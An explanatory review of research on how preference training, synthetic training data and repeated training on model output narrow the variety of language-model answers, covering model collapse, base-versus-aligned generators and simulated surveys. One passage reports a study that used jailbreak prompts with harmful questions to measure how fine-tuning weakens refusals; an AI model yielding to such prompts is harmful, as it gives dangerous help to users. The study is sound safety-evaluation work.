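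When the penalty is weak, a tiny difference in reward can determine which answer the model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the higher-reward answer 52.5% of the time.

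A weak penalty doesn't always favour the answer that was most common at the start. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, but the reference model made the first about 6.7 times as likely. The optimum favours the more common answer when the penalty weight β is above roughly 0.13 and the higher-reward answer when β is below it. This switch does not restore variety, since at β = 0.01 the higher-reward answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the other. Preference training favours the original majority answer only when rewards are close or when the reward itself includes typicality.

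If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the penalty weight β has no effect on their relative odds. Such ties are common in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. At the optimum, correct answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so one that was rare there stays rare compared with the others.

In practice, training did make the narrowing worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving a single answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, so some apparently settled on 2. The formula for the optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because equal rewards should preserve the base model's preference for 1, so something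 in the training process must have contributed. Better optimisation might have helped here, but it would not help when the target itself has a single peak.

### How close real training comes to the optimum

All these calculations describe the end point of perfect training, and developers usually stop well before it. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the amplification of majorities but does not remove it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. In Olmo 3, for example, DPO fell far short of total concentration. The formulas therefore predict the direction of change better than its size, and that direction fits the random-choice results of Samanta and colleagues.

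The larger loss of diversity in Olmo 3 came from SFT, which uses no reward and no KL penalty. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, so a perfectly fitted model reproduces their mix. If 55% of comparable examples express view A, the model expresses A 55% of the time, compared with 88% in the preference-training example with β = 0.1. But if all the examples express A, so does the model. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on one-sided examples, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after seeing only a small fraction of the data. Even models that had initially leaned the other way did this.

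SFT can also increase variety, depending on the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out more varied than the target and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to it. SFT therefore doesn't inherently favour the majority answer. If preference training had already narrowed the answers of the two models that wrote the examples for Olmo 3's Think line, SFT on those examples would narrow Olmo 3's answers too, even though SFT itself uses no raters or rewards.

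## What happens to training data written by a less varied model?

When a less varied model writes training data, rare topics and views become even rarer or disappear, so a model trained on that data sees few or no examples of them. The size of the loss depends largely on what the first model had to work from. If it rewrites millions of different documents, much of the variety comes from those documents, but if it invents a thousand examples from one prompt, it has to supply the variety itself.

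### How much training text models write

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard part of training, and they generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of making it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, or about 40% of the mix if all of them were included. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

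About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens came from rephrasing web text. A model that rephrases a document about an obscure topic still writes about that topic, even if it would never have produced such text without the source. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a mix of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text could reach the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Textbook-style synthetic text on its own led to notably higher error in many domains, perhaps because it covers less of what people write about or because its style is uniform. Niklaus and colleagues found no further benefit from generators above one billion parameters, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data* found no reliable benefit above about eight billion.

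In post-training, developers usually choose an aligned model to write the answers, and often the questions too, because more of its output is usable. *Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen3 base model with an aligned Qwen3 model at writing questions and answers about faults in telephone networks, and checked automatically whether company documents supported each question and answer. Of the aligned model's 394 pairs, 303 passed (77%), compared with 13 of the base model's 386 (3%). At these rates, a developer who needs 10,000 usable pairs would have to generate about 13,000 with the aligned model or 300,000 with the base model.

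The aligned model also did the checking, which may have favoured its own pairs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The aligned model's questions were much more alike than the base model's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 compared with 0.35.

### How a 2% view drops out

Suppose 98% of a population hold one view and 2% hold another, and a base model reproduces these shares. With a sharpening exponent of γ = 2, preference training in effect squares both shares and rescales them:

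0.02² / (0.98² + 0.02²) = 0.0004 / 0.9608 ≈ 0.04%

A developer then generates 1,000 texts. The base model would express the minority view in about 20 of them, and the aligned model in 0.4 on average. The chance that the view is missing from the whole dataset is

- without sharpening: (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion
- with γ = 2: (1 − 0.000416)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 66%.

Generating more text can make the view appear in the data but does not restore its share. The developer would need about 48,000 texts to get 20 that express it, and if a student model reproduced this data perfectly, the view would appear in one of every 2,400 answers. If that student model is later used to generate training data for another model, the loss can grow.

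Sharpening reduces a minority view's share the most when a single view dominates the rest. If the other 98% were instead split evenly between two views, the 2% view would fall to 0.08%, and a dataset would have a 43% chance of not including it.

A student model may still be able to express a view that its fine-tuning data lacks, because the ordinary text it was trained on earlier probably included that view. But the fine-tuning examples strongly influence which answer it gives by default, as Dierking and colleagues found with one-sided data.

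### Base and aligned generators compared

In *BARE*, the most detailed comparison, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 70B three example math problems in the style of GSM8K and had each write 1,000 more with solutions. The aligned model's problems were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.421 compared with 0.313 for the base model, even though the aligned model ran at a higher temperature.

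In a second task, each model wrote 500 posts for internet discussion groups and chose which of 20 groups each post belonged to. The aligned model assigned no posts to six of the groups, while the base model left out only one, a miscellaneous group about religion.

The base model's texts were also worse. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated item among three real ones and asked it to pick out the poor one. Random guessing would miss the generated item 75% of the time. GPT-4o missed the aligned model's maths problems 51% of the time and the base model's 44% of the time. For medical questions, the rates were 73% and 31%.

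Items do well on this test partly by being typical. On some tasks GPT-4o missed the generated item more than 75% of the time, so it chose real items more often than it would have by guessing at random. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it mistook unusual real items for poor ones. A developer who filtered data this way could discard the rare cases that the dataset needs.

In the Base-Refine method (BARE), the base model writes a draft and an aligned model edits it, with instructions to correct errors and remove ambiguity but keep the theme. Because the aligned model edits each draft separately, nothing prompts it to replace an unusual theme with a common one. The edited drafts had an average similarity of 0.305, so they remained varied.

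Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small student, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on each dataset and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems.

| Who wrote the drafts | Who edited them | Mean similarity | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no fine-tuning) | | | 21.8% |
| Aligned Llama | nobody | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | nobody | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Aligned Llama | aligned Llama | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | aligned Llama | 0.305 | 29.8% |
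| Aligned Llama | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

Fine-tuning on the unedited aligned data made the student less accurate than no fine-tuning. However, another table in the paper gives the student's accuracy with this dataset as 22.4%, which would mean the data did no harm and was as useful as the base model's. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the comparison of unedited datasets is weak evidence either way.

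The comparison of edited datasets is more convincing. With the same editor, base drafts gave higher accuracy than aligned drafts, by 4.4 points when Llama edited and 5.0 when GPT-4o did. Llama's edits to the base drafts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so editing helped at least as much as the choice of drafts. The paper's headline figure, a 101% improvement, compares the first dataset in the table with the last and therefore combines the effects of varied drafts, editing and a stronger editor.

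Varied training posts did little to help a classifier identify discussion groups when the posts were of poor quality. Despite the five extra groups, a classifier trained on the base model's posts identified the right group for 29% of real posts, compared with 30% for one trained on the aligned model's posts. Editing the base model's posts raised accuracy to 49%.

The aligned model instead produced the more varied data on a task from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, in which a model predicts the output of a test case. The base model kept repeating phrases from the three examples in its prompt, so its items were more similar to one another (0.468, compared with 0.389 for the aligned model). The student reached 25.6% accuracy with the base model's edited data, slightly below the 26.0% it reached with data from the aligned model alone. When the smaller 8B versions of Llama generated the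 data, the edited base data led to clearly higher accuracy than the aligned data (28.1% compared with 20.6%). The edited base data was again less varied, so variety as measured by similarity can't explain that result.

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer evidence only partly supports BARE. Shi and colleagues applied its two-step design to Qwen3 and got an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the base model and 0.65 for the aligned model. The output kept less of the base model's variety than in BARE, and only 34% of the pairs passed the quality checks.

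*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) reports a contrary result. It compares a teacher that had only been through instruction tuning with one that had completed post-training, including reinforcement learning. Students did notably better when trained on answers from the second teacher. But both teachers answered the same 250,333 requests from a collection of user conversations, so neither had to come up with the requests. When the requests are already varied, the quality of the answers can easily matter more than their variety.

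### Variety from the starting material

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, used the same generator throughout and varied the number of "seed" problems it worked from. They took the seeds from the roughly 7,400 training problems in GSM8K and had GPT-4.1, an aligned model, write variations on each one. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The seven datasets were all about the same size, ranging from about 7 seeds with 999 variations each to about 740 seeds with 9 variations each.

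They measured the result against a reference dataset with one rewritten version of every GSM8K problem. An embedding model turned each text into a point, which gives three distances:

- N is the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text.
- W is the average distance when one pairs generated texts with reference texts as cheaply as possible, while giving every reference text an equal share.
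- κ is the average distance between two reference texts.

The two scores are

fidelity = exp(−N/κ), diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

If every generated problem is a variation on the same reference problem, N is small and fidelity is high. But most of the generated problems must then be paired with distant reference problems, so W is large and diversity is low.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each of seven datasets. The fine-tuned models' accuracy correlated strongly with the datasets' diversity scores (0.973), while its correlation with fidelity was negative and not statistically significant. With so few datasets, almost any quantity that rises with the number of seeds would correlate well with accuracy, so the diversity score may be less precise than the correlation suggests. Still, the experiment shows that more varied seeds produced more accurate models.

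Each dataset also contained its seeds, so datasets with more seeds had more human-written problems. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the gains, because the student did even better when trained on the fully synthetic reference dataset than on the original human data. A larger student, with three billion parameters, gave the same result. GPT-5.2's solutions might also have been clearer than the human ones, which would give the synthetic data another advantage. Either way, an aligned generator produced very good training data when it started from thousands of different problems.

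*VOYAGER* (2025) reports a similar gain from a method that makes generated datasets more varied without training the generator. A Gemma model trained on 1,000 of the more varied questions got 45.7% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 35.7% when trained on 1,000 ordinary generated questions. Training on about 500 of the varied questions gave roughly the same score as training on 1,000 ordinary ones.

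The students' errors may be concentrated where examples are scarce. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) mapped a student's mathematical training examples by their embeddings and found that accuracy was lower in sparsely covered regions. Those regions might contain harder problems, so the researchers generated new examples for them. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples, Mistral 7B solved 72.5% of GSM8K, compared with 55.8% when the starting examples were chosen at random. With 4,500 examples, the gap was smaller, at 74.6% compared with 72.3%. More data can therefore partly make up for badly distributed data, at least in mathematics.

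### One generator or several

Another way to get variety is to use several generators. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers. They replaced the answers with ones from either a single Llama 3.1 model or four models of similar size, then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on the results. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on the human answers.

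Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how hard a text is for a model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1.3 means the model typically gives the next token a probability of 1/1.3, or 77%. The table shows the original Llama 8B's average perplexity on each student's answers.

| Student's fine-tuning data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 1.30 |
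| one small generator | 1.26 |
| four small generators | 1.38 |
| human answers | 2.68 |

Using four generators instead of one closed only about a twelfth of the gap between single-generator and human data. Even this small gain is hard to interpret, because the other three generators write in ways that Llama predicts less well, and the student could copy these without giving more varied answers. Better evidence is that students of both sizes predicted new human answers from Dolly better when trained on data from four generators than from one.

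The generated data varied in meaning by about the same amount whichever model wrote it. The average distance between sentences was 0.95 for synthetic text and 0.97 for human text. This score is a weak measure of narrowing, because the sentences came from answers to many different questions and so differed in topic anyway. The small differences between models are consistent with the convergence that Jiang and colleagues reported.

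Schaffelder and Gatt also tested safety, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. They combined harmful questions with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. Llama 3.1 70B rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and quality, and the researchers classed responses that scored at least 4 on both as most dangerous. Across the original 8B model and its fine-tuned versions, 39.4% of responses met this standard. The version trained on data from a single small generator produced a disproportionate 36.3% of them.

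When trained on data from four generators, the 70B student gave dangerous responses more often as the generators got larger. With a single generator, it gave them less often as the generator went from small to medium size. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models, each with its own way of refusing, may give the student conflicting examples. Training on human data also weakened refusals, though the harmful answers were often of lower quality. Using more sources therefore doesn't reliably protect a student's safety behaviour. Variety alone may not explain the differences, because mixing generators also changes the style of the answers and the safety training behind them.

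The choice of training data also affected how student models judged text. The original 8B model strongly preferred model-written news summaries to human-written ones, with a gap of 0.56 in average preference score. The gap fell to 0.37 after training on data from one generator and to 0.31 after training on data from four, and it disappeared after training on human answers. In the 70B model, synthetic data barely reduced the gap. Developers who use a model with this preference to select training data would tend to discard human writing.

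### What happens to opinions

Most of these experiments used mathematics or other tasks with a right answer, and the evidence on opinions is thin. The closest experiment used film reviews. In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated reviews with the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that steers a model towards the style of a private collection of texts without revealing individual texts. They measured how closely the generated reviews matched real ones with MAUVE, which compares two whole collections of text and gives a score from 0 to 100. The base model's reviews scored 67.8 and the aligned model's scored 7.8.

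Yet the aligned model's reviews were slightly better training data. A classifier trained on them correctly labeled real reviews as positive or negative 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for one trained on the base model's reviews. For biology abstracts and peer reviews, the two models' data gave results within about a percentage point of each other. The base model's data had a clear advantage only on Yelp reviews of businesses, at 85.8% to 76.9%.

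A classifier trained on real reviews labelled the aligned model's reviews almost perfectly, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues take to mean that the model's reviews were plainly positive or plainly negative. People often mix praise and complaint, and the aligned model left out much of this middle ground. Accuracy could still hold up, because leaving it out hardly lowers the score on a test with only "positive" and "negative" labels. An AI judge rated the aligned model's reviews above the real ones for quality, so a quality filter would not have corrected the problem.

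None of these studies trained a student model on generated opinions and then counted the views it could still express. A general diversity score would be a poor substitute for that count. Suppose a dataset matches its reference except that a view expressed in 2% of the texts is missing, and the texts that replaced it are about as far from the originals as any two texts are from each other. Wang and colleagues' diversity score would fall only from 1 to exp(−0.02), or about 0.98.

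## What happens when models are trained on model output again and again?

Rare answers tend to disappear when each new model is trained on the output of earlier ones. If developers keep the original human data and add model output to it, the loss is usually slow and the models stay usable. The loss speeds up when people or filters consistently favor one kind of output, as they do in alignment.

### Sample, refit, repeat

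The simplest example of model collapse uses numbers instead of text. It starts with n numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each round calculates the mean and variance of the current numbers, then replaces them with n new draws from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 article in *Nature* made model collapse widely known, proved that the variance goes to zero as the rounds continue, so eventually every draw gives almost the same number.

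Over many rounds, the variance shrinks even though the usual estimate of it is correct on average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, but a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting value. With n = 10, the variance typically halves about every 6 rounds, and with n = 100, about every 68. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a new sampling error and nothing corrects the earlier ones.

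Researchers call this version replacement. In the alternative, accumulation, each new batch joins a pool that still contains the original data, and the next bell curve is fitted to the whole pool. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, analysed this case. As Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the result, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

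sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 10, this is 0.838 / 0.993, or about 84%. For n = 100, it is about 98%.

The fraction follows from how little each new batch changes a large pool. When the pool holds t batches, the newest one shifts the pool's mean by only 1/t of its own sampling error, which multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²). The terms 1/t² have a finite sum, so the later losses become negligible, and multiplying all the factors gives the sine formula. Under replacement, the newest batch is the entire pool, so every round removes the same expected fraction of the variance.

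### Replacement and accumulation in trained models

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with accumulating it, using small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the first model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it write a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone (replacement) or on all the stories so far (accumulation). Error on held-out stories rose with each round under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Because the accumulating models had more data, the researchers also tried replacement with collections that grew at the same rate, and those models still got worse, but more slowly.

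GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from aligned models. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well rare material in human writing survives when models are trained repeatedly on model output.

An experiment with photographs of faces is more informative about rare material. Under replacement, the image model eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, its error rose much more slowly and its faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues present accumulation as a way to avoid collapse. That is fair if collapse means that the model becomes useless, but accumulation may still lose rare features such as glasses.

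Developers can't keep training on a pool of data that grows indefinitely. When Kazdan and colleagues trained each generation of models on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance declined slowly.

Keeping the real data and adding model output to it doesn't guarantee that models stay accurate either. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove in *When Models Don't Collapse* that this accumulation keeps models close to the truth even as the share of real data falls towards zero, if the models meet certain smoothness conditions and each batch is large enough. The required batch size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. But they also construct families of models in which the first model is excellent and the second already has a substantial chance of failing, even with all the real data still in the pool. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the favourable conditions,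 at least approximately.

### How much of the dispute is about definitions?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It reports that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that mixing in real data does not generally prevent it.

Dohmatob and colleagues' main theorem concerns linear regression, where a model learns a rule that connects inputs to a numerical label. A fixed share p of the training examples gets its labels from a slightly wrong rule. The error can fall towards zero as the dataset grows if all the data is real, but with the mixture it levels off at about p² times a number that reflects how far the wrong rule is from the right one. They use "collapse" to mean that adding more data cannot bring the error below this level.

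The error floor can be very low. Compared with training on synthetic data alone, it is a ten-thousandth as high with 1% synthetic data, a hundredth with 10%, and a quarter with 50%. A model that has "collapsed" in this sense at 1% could still be extremely accurate.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, by contrast, use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. Error can stop falling without growing, so both results can be true of the same model. The set-ups also differ. Barzilai and Shamir point out that Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of training with a fixed source of bad labels, so no model in their theorem learns from an earlier one.

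Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any increase in error is collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, all variance to vanish, rare data to disappear, or the model to produce things that never occurred in the real data. Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

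Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. However, they expect some real tail data to be lost and say that the harm often falls on subgroups. They also accept that synthetic data may change how much models gain from additional data, which is close to what Dohmatob and colleagues claim. The two sides therefore disagree more about which outcome to call "model collapse" than about the mathematics.

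The size of the effect in large language models is still an open question. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that language models performed worse as the proportion of synthetic data in their training rose. But in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a mixture with one third rephrased web text sped up training, so the proportion alone does not determine the result.

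### Total collapse is slow, but rare items can vanish quickly

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long a total collapse would take. They imagine a dataset of D items in several categories, where each round replaces all the items with D new ones drawn according to the categories' current shares. The expected number of rounds until only one category remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. They conclude that for a dataset as large as the internet, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

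That is reassuring about total collapse, but rare categories can still disappear. In the same process, a rare category's survival depends almost entirely on how many examples it has, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The table gives the chance that a category has disappeared, calculated for a very large dataset.

| Examples at the start | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
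|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

These figures assume replacement, which is unrealistic for the web as a whole. With accumulation, the original examples stay in the pool, so the category can't disappear from it completely. The calculation also assumes that each model reproduces the shares in its data without bias. A model that already favours common answers would lose the rare categories sooner.

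### Preference as selection

In the experiments and calculations so far, every output had the same chance of entering the next training set. In practice, people publish the outputs they like, and developers filter out those that score badly. Preference training has a similar effect, because it makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that people prefer.

The model in the earlier example expresses views A and B equally often, while 55% of raters prefer A. If outputs enter the next training set in proportion to these preferences, each round multiplies the odds of A by 55/45. After ten rounds, A makes up 88% of answers, the same share as after one round of ideal preference training with β = 0.1.

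Human data can stop this process if its share stays constant. If half of every training set is human text split evenly between the views, A's share settles at about 55%. With 10% human text it settles at about 79%, and with none it approaches 100%.

Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed loops of this kind in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Qiao and colleagues cite them for the finding that curating data by preference eliminates variance and amplifies bias, and extend the analysis to accumulating data.

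Qiao and colleagues add a selection step to the bell-curve model with accumulation. Each round generates more numbers than it needs and keeps only the fraction that scores best, for example the numbers nearest to some target. The selected numbers join the pool, which still includes the original real data. They prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero. After t rounds, the variance is at most a constant times t^(−ψ), where ψ depends on how strongly selection narrows each batch. This bound is a power law, so it falls quickly at first and then slowly.

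In a simplified case where the mean is already at the target and the batches are very large, round t multiplies the pool's variance by 1 − ψ/(t + 1), where ψ is the share of a batch's variance that selection removes.

| Outputs kept each round | ψ | Variance left after 10 rounds | Variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| nearest 90% | 0.38 | 45% | 20% |
| nearest 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2% |
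| nearest 25% | 0.97 | 10% | 1% |

Discarding only the most unusual tenth of the outputs removes more than half of the variance within ten rounds. Without this selection, batches of this size would lose almost no variance.

The theorem assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the score has a single peak, with the process starting near that peak and staying there. This may describe a reward that favours one ideal style of answer, but not a public divided between two opposing views. "Even when real data are kept" means only that the real data stay in the pool while their share shrinks, to one eleventh after ten rounds and about 1% after a hundred. If real data always made up at least 20% of the pool, at least 20% of the original variance would survive, however strict the selection.

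Qiao and colleagues also tested image generators. In each round, they generated four times as many images as they needed, compared them with a reference set and kept a quarter. When the reference set contained only aeroplanes, the selected images quickly became less varied. They then used less extreme but still unbalanced reference sets and measured diversity by recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, three existing selection methods scored between 0.35 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 for random selection.

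On the other two image collections, the same methods scored at least as well as random selection. On one of these, a collection of faces, they scored 0.46 to 0.51, while random selection scored 0.28. By this measure, biased selection therefore reduced diversity on only one of the three collections. The researchers left the real images out of the accumulating pool, so the experiments do not test the theorem's most striking claim.

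Selection can also reduce collapse, as it did when the reference sets were representative. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, find that repeated training does not cause collapse if an external verifier, a person or a better model, checks the synthetic data. These findings are compatible with the theorem because a good verifier adds information that the generator lacks. A narrow verifier removes whatever it does not recognise, and raters who prefer familiar text would be narrow in this sense even if they were excellent at spotting mistakes.

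The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the share of human text is falling. Spennemann (2025), cited in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026), estimates that roughly 30% of the internet was generated content as of 2025. Such estimates are uncertain because machine-written text is increasingly hard to detect. The share in training data may also be quite different, since developers filter web text and add their own synthetic text. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it an open question whether the human share will approach zero.

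### Are small communities hit first?

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will affect low-resource languages and marginalised communities earlier and more severely than others. They use "low-resource" to describe both communities with little data online and those without the money or computing power to collect data and train their own models.

Generated text can more easily swamp a small body of real text, and the language or views in that text are already rare. Jarvis and colleagues accept much of what Schaeffer and colleagues say about exaggerated fears, but object that the estimate of trillions of models assumes abundant data, which many languages don't have. The survival table supports this objection, since a category with few examples can disappear while the full dataset barely changes.

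Replacing the lost material is also expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel (2025) that paying people for the text in a training dataset would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. A community that can't afford new human text may use synthetic text to stay visible in multilingual datasets, which dilutes its own data.

Filtering training data can worsen the loss of diversity. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used collection of web text, excludes any text containing one of about 400 "bad" words. This filter removed much abuse, but also text in which marginalised groups had reclaimed such words. A detector used to filter out machine-written text could also remove uncommon but authentic language by mistaking it for model output.

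There is little direct evidence. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were. English and French were more predictable than Indonesian and Albanian. When the researchers added generated sentences to the collection, the distributions for all languages shifted towards greater predictability and began to overlap. They call the result preliminary, and they report the sample size inconsistently. The caption gives 15,000 original sentences per language and 5,000 generated ones, while the text gives 16,000 and 2,000.

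A more basic problem is that the test does not appear to have involved training a new model on the mixed data. Adding predictable sentences to a collection makes it more predictable, whether or not a model later trained on it loses information. GPT-2 was also trained mostly on English, so its difficulty with Albanian reflects its own training data more than how a modern multilingual model would handle the language. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, neither of which is an obvious example of a low-resource language.

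Evidence on viewpoints is just as limited. Jarvis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-2 came to favour right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning on a politically balanced set of American news. This suggests that balanced starting data may not be enough to keep a model balanced, but it does not show that minority views in particular become less common.

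Whether small communities are harmed first depends on how the share of synthetic text differs between languages, which nobody in this debate has measured. If generated text grows in proportion to existing text, every language will have a similar share, and Jarvis and colleagues concede that high-resource languages might suffer more at first. They think it more plausible that cheap generation will spread faster than the means to produce human text, which would leave poorer communities with a larger synthetic share. Multilingual models also have some protection against losing rare languages, because users usually tell them which language to write in, so whether a rare language appears doesn't usually depend on how common it is relative to English.

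### Strong skills improve while weak ones decline

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that models lose some skills more than others. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, they had models write new problems for their own training, and another model, GPT-5 mini, checked and corrected the answers. In each of five rounds, they added 500 problems to a pool that still contained the human-written ones, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool.

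Luo and colleagues estimated the models' skills with a method from educational testing that infers which skills a student has mastered from their right and wrong answers. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, Llama 3 8B Instruct improved at some types of school mathematics problems it already handled well, such as those about money, but got worse at some it had not fully mastered, including algebra and scheduling. They call this a polarisation of competence. Models that write their own exercises tend to produce more of what they are already good at, so they train little on their weaker skills.

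The skill estimates are rough. A language model decided which skills each problem required, no expert checked its labels, and the researchers fixed in advance how often a model would slip or guess correctly. They call the scores a heuristic rather than a calibrated measurement.

The overall accuracy figures are more reliable, and they show no collapse in the everyday sense. Luo and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. With two ordinary methods of generating problems, every model's average accuracy was slightly higher after five rounds than at the start, but 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower than after training on the human-written problems alone. Adding the synthetic problems therefore reduced accuracy. Synthetic problems that targeted each model's weak skills, and were selected to be neither too easy nor too hard, raised average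 accuracy above the human-only level in all five models.

Luo and colleagues also cite *Iterative Finetuning Is Mostly Idempotent* by Roe and colleagues (2026), who found that behavioural traits mostly stabilised rather than intensified when models were repeatedly fine-tuned on their own output. Repetition alone may therefore change a trait little in the short run, so what people select between rounds and how much human data they keep become more important.

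## How much human disagreement is lost in simulated surveys?

Simulated surveys lose most of the disagreement among people with similar profiles. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had two models imitate 14,000 real Europeans. One model kept about a third of the human variation that a person's profile doesn't explain, and the other kept less than a fifth. The total spread of answers can still be close to the human spread, because models also exaggerate the differences between profiles. Post-training contributes to the loss, but nobody has shown how much.

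### How a simulated survey works

To simulate a survey, a researcher starts with a list of people to imitate, usually real respondents to an existing survey. A program turns each person's details into a persona, adds a survey question with its answer options, and sends this prompt to a model. It records the option the model picks, repeats this for each question and person, and combines the answers as if they came from a poll.

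An example prompt from Suchecki and Florès describes a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who has 14 years of education and a paid job. It also lists 21 personal values, such as caring for nature, and how closely each one fits her. The model must then reply with just its choice from five levels of worry about climate change.

Most researchers ask the model each question in a fresh conversation. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found this approach in 66 of 75 papers. In 17 papers, including some of those 66, researchers asked for many answers at once. Lam and colleagues compared the two methods using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Singaporean part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They had the model imitate each of 2,012 respondents 30 times on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Asking everything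 at once halved the cost, from about $600 to $300, and was at least as accurate. With both methods, the averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little and the connections between opinions were not much like those among real Singaporeans.

Interest in simulated surveys goes back to Argyle and colleagues' 2023 experiments with GPT-3. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review, simulated and actual votes in three American presidential elections correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. Vote choice is a fairly easy test, since it has two main options and party loyalty predicts the answer well. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues warned that simulated answers varied less than human ones and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date it was run.

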